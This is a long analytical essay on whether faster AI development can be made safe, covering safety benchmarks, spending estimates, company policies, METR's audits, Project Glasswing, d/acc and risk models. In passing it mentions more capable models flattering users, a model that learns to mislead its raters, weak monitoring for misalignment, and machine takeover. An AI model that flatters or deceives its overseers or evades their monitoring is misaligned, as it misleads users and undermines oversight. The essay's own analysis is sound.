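The second of these complicates the accelerationists' faith in courts. Delaney and colleagues note that a company that shows how its products might be unsafe is more likely to lose a later negligence case. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages it to fix the faults it knows about but discourages it from looking for more.

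Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well, because it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than corporate incentives do. They also found that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into one neglected topic, AI with formal safety guarantees. Although small by industry standards, that is a large sum for a topic on which the three companies had published two papers.

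A count of papers is a rough guide to what companies do. Companies may keep work on robustness secret to avoid helping attackers, and the search missed some of DeepMind's research on interacting agents. More seriously for this question, the study covers only research into building safe AI systems. It leaves out the area where Nielsen expects the largest shortage, which is protection in the rest of society, such as using AI to strengthen computer networks against attack.

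Research topics have also changed since 2024. Only four of the 80 papers dealt mainly with power-seeking, model organisms or the control of models that may be misaligned. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report sets out a formal model of misalignment in high-stakes settings and also covers the risks of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons. So companies can take up a neglected danger as it comes closer. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* finds AI companies "surprisingly diligent" in mapping the risks of their technology, but argues that differences between their safety and compliance frameworks show how they choose which risks to put first.

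### Safety scores that rise with capability

Customers and governments can reward the safer company only if they can tell which one it is, and safety scores may mislead them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. The title refers to passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which they put on a common scale in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, gave them the direction *PC*₁ along which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its position along that direction:

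capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

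| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists users' attempts to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
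| Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

The results at the top of the table give accelerationists some support. If larger models avoid misconceptions without special effort, nobody needs to fund that kind of safety separately, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve. The results at the bottom support the other side. More capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, as expected given their greater knowledge overall. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Customers may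 enjoy that, so the market could reward a fault that harms them.

The choice of measure can make a gain in accuracy look like a gain in calibration. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same test. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that reported the Brier score could announce better calibration every time it trained a larger, more accurate model.

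These correlations describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. A developer who trains specifically against flattery might reduce it even in a large model, so the correlations do not show that safety and capability are inseparable. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark good, since the benchmark might measure nothing of interest.

Safety has remained hard to measure since those models. Ryan quotes a research post in which Anthropic says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour). The company warns that developers can easily manipulate existing tests, and that results can change with the order of the possible answers to a question. It also warns that single questions don't test whether people can extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.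 Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, but here it casts doubt on the scores that it and its competitors use to advertise their models.

### What society should spend

Judging the second half of the co-accelerationist claim, that nobody else fills the gap, requires some idea of how much safety would be enough. The economist Charles Jones tries to estimate this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade at least that high.

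He then uses the value that US policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger would arrive at some point in the next 20 years, the country could spread the cost over that period and could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones considered in a formal model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

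That last condition matters because accelerationists often dismiss concern about extinction as depending on astronomical numbers of future people. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Both arguments depend on there being something useful to buy. Jones says the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is, and a much smaller budget would be right if most of the money went to research that made no difference. The comparison with Covid is also loose. People stayed at home partly to protect themselves and knew that it reduced infection, while nobody has comparable evidence about what reduces the risk from superintelligence. A reader who puts the risk at a tenth of Jones's 1% would still value avoiding it at $10,000 a person.

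Estimates of what society spends now are much weaker. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with the help of AI, summarises Jones's range for the United States as 1% to 8% of GDP, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. (If 1% is $290 billion, 8% is over $2 trillion.) The title puts the shortfall at more than three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. That would imply current spending of less than $290 million a year measured against the bottom of the dollar range, or less than $1.5 billion measured against the top.

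Neither number is reliable. Any total depends on whether one counts work such as RLHF, which makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and a generous count of company budgets could raise it a good deal. But even a tenfold underestimate would not change the conclusion, because ten times the lower number is still only a hundredth of the least that Jones's model usually recommends.

Spending on capability is much easier to find. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Anthropic will spend that over several years, and much of the computing will serve customers, so it is not a research budget. Some of it may also support safety research. Still, this one company's commitment is larger than the low end of Jones's annual range for the whole country.

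### Who fills the gap

Some people, including some at AI companies, supply safety without a commercial reason. Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of Anthropic's decisions, which thezvi accepts came at substantial cost. The company supported a California AI safety law, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and filtered biological questions very aggressively. The strict filter is a clear case of a company supplying non-market safety, because it annoys paying customers to protect strangers. Amodei grants that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, and a reputation for caution may help a company in the long run. But the list is evidence against the view that companies never act against their short-term interest.

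Nielsen objects that such behaviour will not last. He expects the companies that grow fastest to dominate, and he thinks companies will support safety where it helps growth and suppress it where it does not, whatever their leaders intend. Anthropic's recent history partly supports him. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company once committed to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control, but it dropped this unilateral commitment in the third version, adopted in 2026. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Rivals had not made the same promise, so keeping it would have meant falling behind them, which is the pressure Nielsen describes.

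Professional norms are also under strain. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and resigned over more ordinary dangers. If he is right, markets are also failing to supply some of the safety they ought to. But he is one witness with a strong view, and an employee who thought the culture was sound would have had no reason to resign and write about it.

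Outside the companies, nonprofits do a good deal with little money. The Center for AI Safety produced CheatBench and the study of safetywashing, and METR, another nonprofit, does much of the independent checking of the leading models. Governments acted against earlier dangers with clean air laws and the nuclear and ozone treaties, and Nielsen observes that people respond better when they expect a worse threat. He thinks AI is harder because people disagree so much about how bad the threat is, and because some companies have an interest in prolonging that disagreement.

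METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an outside audit of whether safety is sufficient today. A section of the February 2026 report argued that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

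In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, its reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

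Accelerationists can point out that METR, an outsider, saw private material, published a critical report and still agreed that the risk was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Every company in the industry is trying to build more capable models, which would weaken that reason.

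## Can protective work be advanced ahead of dangerous capability?

Co-accelerationists want protection to be ready before AI companies build models capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This requires speeding up protective work more than dangerous capability.

Research can give defenders an advantage even if it also speeds up a dangerous technology, as long as it speeds up the defence more. Suppose it would bring the technology forward by one year and the defence against it forward by three. Defenders would gain two years on attackers, but people working on other defences would have one year less. If the research brought both forward by one year, defenders would gain nothing and people working on other defences would still lose a year.

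### Differential technological development

Bostrom's 2002 definition of differential technological development, which Nielsen quotes in full, calls for slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His 2019 version gives priority to slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it, and it replaces "implementation" with "development". That change matters because a government can slow implementation by keeping an invention out of use, but to slow development it has to discourage people from inventing.

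Bostrom proposed advancing protective technologies first partly because he thought bans probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted researchers to develop defences against such robots before many powers had offensive versions, and to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

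Nielsen finds this too dismissive of partial bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still benefit him. He also thinks public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly to develop that nobody built them, even though they might have been profitable. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales of its chipmaking machines to China, and Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to copy the machines.

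In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the protective technologies. He acknowledged its dangers but thought people would have to face them eventually. He argued that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that this holds only if superintelligence helps defenders more than attackers. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether people classify technologies according to whichever danger they are discussing at the time. In 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI.

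Bostrom, who named the category, included superintelligence in it, the technology that many people who now use the term would most like to delay. The idea can still be useful. Bostrom was reasoning about the order in which technologies arrive, and whether superintelligence protects people depends on which other dangers are coming and how soon. Nobody can therefore decide whether a technology is protective by looking at the technology alone.

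### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's version adds a concern about who holds power. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to Andreessen's manifesto and agrees with much of it. Buterin thinks even a decade of delay does great harm, and points out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century far exceeds the losses from both world wars. But he does not believe that the pursuit of profit will lead people to the right technologies. The air became cleaner and solar panels became cheap because campaigners, engineers and governments worked at it for decades. He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it may surpass human minds.

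The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin divides defence into four areas.

| Area | Main threats | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large scale | War and broken supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Physical, small scale | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, rapid tests, vaccines |
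| Cyber | Attacks in which people readily agree who the attacker is | Hardened operating systems, secure chips, cryptography |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which shows corrections that users across the political spectrum approve |

Buterin stresses decentralisation because he believes that free institutions survive best where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people tend to end up under a strong protector, and Buterin distrusts such protectors. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and notes that government-funded research may have started the pandemic. He wants protections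 that work even if the people in charge are incompetent or malicious.

He illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears in a city where buildings already filter their air and people carry devices that detect it. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the virus is gone within two months. The mechanism is sound. An epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so this kind of defence can work even if many people ignore it.

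Nielsen and Buterin both want more capability, and both think markets leave out some of the protection people need. But Nielsen's condition is about whether total protection is sufficient, while Buterin's d/acc is advice about which projects to choose and sets no level of protection that they must reach together. Every builder could follow that advice and the protection might still not be enough. A powerful world agency that kept everyone safe could meet Nielsen's condition and still be the kind of institution Buterin wants to avoid.

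Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires the vision but says it omits how to make safety profitable. The makers of the Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. His main objection is that if nobody can defend against some recipes for ruin, the only protection may be for nobody to learn them, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the more practical difficulty that builders would have to keep choosing defensive projects long after everyone now in the movement has died, even when incentives favor other work.

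Decentralisation may also be hard to maintain in AI. Buterin doubts that a balance between many AI systems of similar strength would last, though some people hope it would keep the systems in check. On Ethereum, the share of the network running the most popular software, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, and he says that took deliberate effort. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could make a similar effort. Nielsen also doubts that the balance would last, because information markets often leave one or a few winners.

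The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him his programme would suit a world with half a century to prepare, but that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. His 2025 answer starts with legal liability, which could extend even to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working. The signatures would apply to all of these chips at once, so no government could keep its own running while others stopped.

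Both measures would give people time to build defences, but Buterin calls them temporary because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Here d/acc comes close to Nielsen's condition, since both would hold capability back when protection lags. But Buterin would act on "warning signs" of catastrophic behaviour, a lower standard than showing in advance that protection is sufficient.

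### Hard cases

Buterin concedes that some technologies could be classed as either defensive or offensive, but says people also argue about what counts as "freedom" without giving up the idea. Nielsen takes the problem more seriously, because funders have started using this distinction to choose projects and could make matters worse by mistake. He has heard well-informed people disagree about whether the same technology is "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive.

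In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield, nicknamed "Star Wars", to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Although it was meant only to shoot down missiles, the shield might have made nuclear war more likely. Each superpower refrained from attacking partly because the other could retaliate. With a shield, the United States could have struck first and had less to fear from whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left, and Soviet leaders who foresaw this might have acted rashly. Conversely, weapons that a country keeps only for retaliation may deter a war, even though they are built to devastate an enemy.

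Buterin hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people keep up with superintelligence instead of becoming its pets. He accepts that reading and writing people's thoughts is dangerous, and wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work. Nielsen warns that companies or governments could use the interfaces to influence or dominate people.

Nielsen also argues that even a perfectly secure device would give people more access to catastrophic technology, because greater intelligence does so whether it runs on silicon or in an enhanced brain. Buterin can answer that independent superintelligences would be worse. They classify the device differently because Buterin is thinking mainly about machines that displace people, and Nielsen about what anybody could do with so much power.

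Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, though a government can turn one into a weapon by denying it to an enemy, or by immunising its own side before releasing a disease. Invaders are said to have deliberately spread smallpox among peoples who had less immunity than they did. Research in this area can also produce unpleasant surprises, as when scientists in the 2000s accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse.

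Many people see geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, as a possible defence against global warming. In 2019 Bostrom advised against developing forms of it that would let individuals change the climate drastically on their own. His advice would not apply to a method that worked only if many governments took part. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

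In all these cases the danger depends on who has the technology, who lacks it and how they expect each other to behave. People therefore have to judge a specific plan for using a technology, since giving a vaccine to everyone is a different plan from giving it to one army. They can do this reasonably well for technologies that are nearly ready. Nielsen calls flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering clear examples of protective work. This is much harder for basic research whose uses lie decades ahead, so he wants people with different views to reassess such work independently and regularly. It also helps to ask whether a plan would give a rival reason to react. Clean indoor air in one country, for example, gives no neighbour a reason to attack it.

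### Alignment research

Alignment research is the most important test case, because its purpose is protective and AI companies sell the results. Nielsen blames reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for helping to start the AI race, but does not estimate how much later the race would have begun without it. Paul Christiano, who began developing the method, guessed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that his work on it from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

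He had several reasons for such a low figure. Other people would have used human feedback sooner or later, and training a model to imitate good conversations works nearly as well. If developers had left their models rude and unhelpful, the public would have underestimated their abilities, and investment would have risen more abruptly once people realised their mistake. He also thinks researchers need to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails. For example, they could not properly examine how a model learns to mislead its raters until someone had trained models on ratings.

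A commenter on the post strongly disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

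The two came closer to agreement after comparing total investment. The commenter put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected more of the new money to go directly into general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks.

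Microsoft's early Bing Chat misbehaved, which gave the commenter's view some support. The commenter cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the next best method produced something Microsoft could hardly sell, and imitation was a poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano believed.

These guesses are rough, and Christiano was defending his own work, but even the highest is about four months. That is short compared with Nielsen's 2024 guess of one to three decades until superintelligence, though it is about 5% of the six years that Buterin's critics feared. Nielsen can fairly add that companies keep adopting new alignment methods, each of which may shorten the time left further. The commenter also worried that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors and made regulation harder, which an estimate in weeks leaves out. The exchange therefore supports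 Nielsen's view that alignment research can speed up the race, but it gives little reason to think that the lost time outweighs what people learned.

Nielsen also argues that alignment cannot last. A developer trying to make a system understand reality as deeply as possible can check its answers against the world, but making it withhold dangerous truths requires people to agree on which truths are dangerous, and they keep changing their minds. Unrestricted systems are therefore easier to build. Armies and intelligence agencies will want them, and can adapt the techniques that made consumer chatbots polite. Unless one organisation dominates everyone else, other people will build superintelligences with conflicting aims.

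This argument is stronger against refusals than against alignment as a whole. A general who wants a system to design weapons doesn't want it to refuse, but he does want it to follow his orders. Hardly anyone has a reason to build a machine that ignores its owner. Methods that keep a system under its owner's control may therefore spread along with the technology, while restrictions that protect other people disappear. That would reduce the danger of a machine takeover, but not the danger that worries Nielsen more, which is that people will use these systems to harm others.

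AI companies also defend their work by saying that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for alignment in the narrow sense but says it also brings capable, unaligned systems closer. In January 2024 he was nonetheless starting to think it plausible that protective work may depend on superintelligence, which he called "an unsettling prospect". If so, Bostrom's 2002 list looks less strange. But people would struggle to improve AI for safety research alone. A system that could judge an argument without an answer key would help the people building the next model as much as it would help alignment researchers.

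### Would safety only postpone a worse disaster?

Safety work might also do harm by succeeding. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her, so nobody should give her any. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

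1. A serious failure is certain to happen. They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument by Cappelen and colleagues implies that people should not make AI safer. They present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, does not help the instruments become more dangerous.

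A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose each new generation of AI has the same chance *p* of causing the first disaster, if earlier generations have not. A disaster in the first generation does damage *D*, and each later generation multiplies the damage by *g*. The expected damage from the first disaster is then

*pD* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

provided that *g*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. Safety measures reduce *p*. The table compares a 20% chance of disaster per generation with a 10% chance.

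| Change in damage per generation | Expected damage if *p* = 20% | Expected damage if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% (*g* = 1.1) | 1.7*D* | 10*D* |
| Stays the same (*g* = 1) | *D* | *D* |
| Falls by 10% (*g* = 0.9) | 0.71*D* | 0.53*D* |

If the damage a disaster would do keeps rising, halving the chance of disaster makes the expected damage six times as large, because the disaster tends to come much later. Cappelen and colleagues have this situation in mind. But safety measures help if society's protections improve fast enough for each generation to threaten less damage than the last.

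The first row also assumes the climb never ends. If people stopped after five generations, halving *p* would raise the chance of getting through without a disaster from 33% to 59%. Expected damage would fall from 0.79*D* to 0.49*D*, even though the damage from a disaster rose by 10% a generation. Decelerationists can therefore avoid the puzzle by ending the climb, and co-accelerationists by making falls less harmful.

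Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could make AI failures less harmful for long. They argue that all protections rely on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to reach because it requires ever more precision, whereas doing damage requires none. Even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more harm the more powerful the systems had become.

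These are good reasons to doubt any defence that has to work every time, but not every defence has to. In Buterin's story, the epidemic would die out even if 40% of people ignored the advice. How reliable a defence must be depends on the threat. A self-copying machine that could spread again from a single surviving copy would be much harder to contain than a virus that needs a steady supply of new hosts.

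The argument also depends on judging safety by the first disaster alone, which can mislead. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first disaster would then be worse. They answer that AI disasters are less fixed than these attacks, and that the loss of the village might have led the town to protect itself. That is possible, but anyone who relies on it accepts certain deaths in the hope that others will learn from them.

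Nielsen says alignment, the kind of safety that companies sell, helps them build and sell stronger systems. Protection in the rest of society could also encourage companies to build stronger systems, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that efforts to limit damage may delay failure. But protection such as an air filter in a school does not help a company train its next model.

### Giving defenders a head start

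Anthropic tried another way to put protection first in April 2026, when it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. The aim was to let defenders use the model before attackers could. This differs from developing a protective technology before a dangerous one, because the protection and the danger came from the same model.

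Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. But the software stays vulnerable until someone fixes the flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and could confirm that they had patched only 97, or about 6%.

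The figure is low partly because maintainers had had only a few weeks, and partly because there are too few people to do the work. Anthropic says that progress was once limited by how fast people could find flaws, and is now limited by how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to design fixes. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to steadily shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches. The programme has since added about 150 organisations.

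Outsiders have found the results hard to check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the programme "a fantastic PR move", says Anthropic withholds details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record and could not reconcile the entries with the 421 fixes claimed there. One list had 70 flaws with identifiers from the standard public catalogue, and another had 82. VulnCheck suspected careless bookkeeping and still considers AI tools such as Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

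If Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws, defenders could have found many of these without early access to it. Restricting the model might still have helped defenders if it was better at exploiting flaws, since that is the skill attackers need.

The head start also lasted only two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Less than three weeks earlier, 1,499 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no confirmed patch. There was enough time to find flaws but not to fix most of them, so a company that wants to give defenders a useful lead has to base its length on how fast people can install patches.

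Defenders would gain more by examining a design before anyone relies on it, because its designers can still change or abandon it without anyone having to install a patch.

### Would the same approach work in biology?

Software ought to be one of the easiest areas for defenders to get ahead in, because they can test a fix immediately and copy it at almost no cost. But people still have to check the fix and install it. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

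People cannot replace their immune systems the way programmers can replace a flawed design. AI could help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Some delay is also unavoidable because nobody can tailor a vaccine to an unidentified virus. Buterin hopes that people all over the world will be able to get a vaccine within a month of an outbreak. He also noted in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days, unless the laboratory caught the order.

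Air filters and ultraviolet lamps avoid part of this delay because they work against viruses that nobody has identified. Buterin reports that Balvi, a fund created from a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has supported research on both, as well as cheap air-quality tests and open-source vaccines. He compares the effort to the 19th-century engineering that defeated cholera by cleaning up water. The comparison also suggests that the work may be slow, because people must install the equipment in buildings and maintain it.

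AI can do little to shorten the time it takes to install defenses. Suppose attackers need two years to design a virus, while defenders need two years to design a better filter and five more to install it. If AI cuts both design times to two months, attackers are ready in two months and defenders in five years and two months. Defenders are still five years behind, but they now have two months instead of two years to notice the threat and respond before the virus is ready.

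Defenders can avoid that race by installing protections that already exist. Cleaning indoor air, for example, requires no advance in AI and doesn't help anyone build a more capable model or a more dangerous virus. The obstacles are money, labour and the years it takes to refit buildings.

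## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Refitting buildings takes years, which is a reason to hold back dangerous capability until the protections are ready. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. Whether faster progress makes people safer depends on whether waiting is more dangerous than going ahead.

### Annual risk and step risk

Annual risk builds up with each year a society stays in a dangerous situation. For example, while rival countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year brings some chance of war. Step risk comes from doing something new. The physicists who asked in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere were worried about a step risk, because the danger would arise only at the first test. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) credits Bostrom with introducing the distinction.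 The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

Faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to annual risks on the way to advanced AI, so less of that risk accumulates. It also leaves them less time to prepare, which may raise the step risk, meaning the risk from the transition itself.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and that it ends once people have safely built superintelligence. On a slow path they take 50 years and then face a step risk of 5%. On a fast path they take 25 years and face a step risk of 10%. If *h* is the annual risk, *T* the number of years and *s* the step risk, then

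total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *s*)

People on the slow path have a 95.1% chance of getting through the 50 years and a 95% chance of surviving the step. Multiplying the two gives 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. On the fast path the chances are 97.5% and 90%, and the total risk is about 12.2%. Halving the wait reduces the risk from waiting by only about 2.4 percentage points, so the fast path is safer only if the risk of its step is below about 7.3%.

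The result changes with the annual risk.

| Annual risk | Total risk, slow path | Total risk, fast path | Fast path is safer if its step risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.3% | 18.3% | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| 0.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The two paths are equally dangerous if the annual risk from causes other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, is about 0.22%. Two people could therefore agree on everything else about AI and still disagree about speed, because one thinks these other risks are higher.

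The example also assumes that superintelligence ends the annual risk. If the same 0.1% continued afterwards, reaching superintelligence early would not reduce the total risk. Over the first 50 years, that risk would be 14.4% on the fast path and 9.6% on the slow one. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of new threats, in which case the annual risk might even rise. An accelerationist therefore has to believe that the world will be safer after superintelligence than before it.

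The total risk also depends on how much each year of waiting lowers the step risk. In the example, 25 extra years lower it by five percentage points, or 0.2 points a year, about twice the annual risk that each extra year adds. In general, Binder's model implies that people should go ahead when another year of waiting would add as much risk as it removes. Binder was surprised at how easily a step risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble.

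### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Accelerationists can draw on a model by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner summarized its message in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world in which the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the annual risks over all future time. A growing society passes through each level of technology once. If it moves through a dangerous level twice as fast, that level adds half as much to *X*. So faster growth reduces the total, unless the annual risk never falls towards zero, in which case catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stagnation also makes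 catastrophe certain eventually, because the annual risk never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The annual risk might be lower there, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This gives no reason to expect that the danger will ever fall. Their main model supplies one by letting society buy safety. People could consume an amount *A*, which rises with technology, but they choose to consume only a share *x* of it and give up the rest, through bans on risky products or spending on protection. The annual risk is

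*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *k* sets the overall level of danger, *α* measures how quickly new technology adds to it, and *β* measures how much people reduce it by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is larger than *α*, so a society that stopped raising its consumption and spent all further growth on safety could reduce the risk.

A planner then chooses *x* to make people as well off as possible over time. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up no consumption and the annual risk rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so the planner gives up more and more consumption and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Faster growth makes the risk start falling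 sooner.

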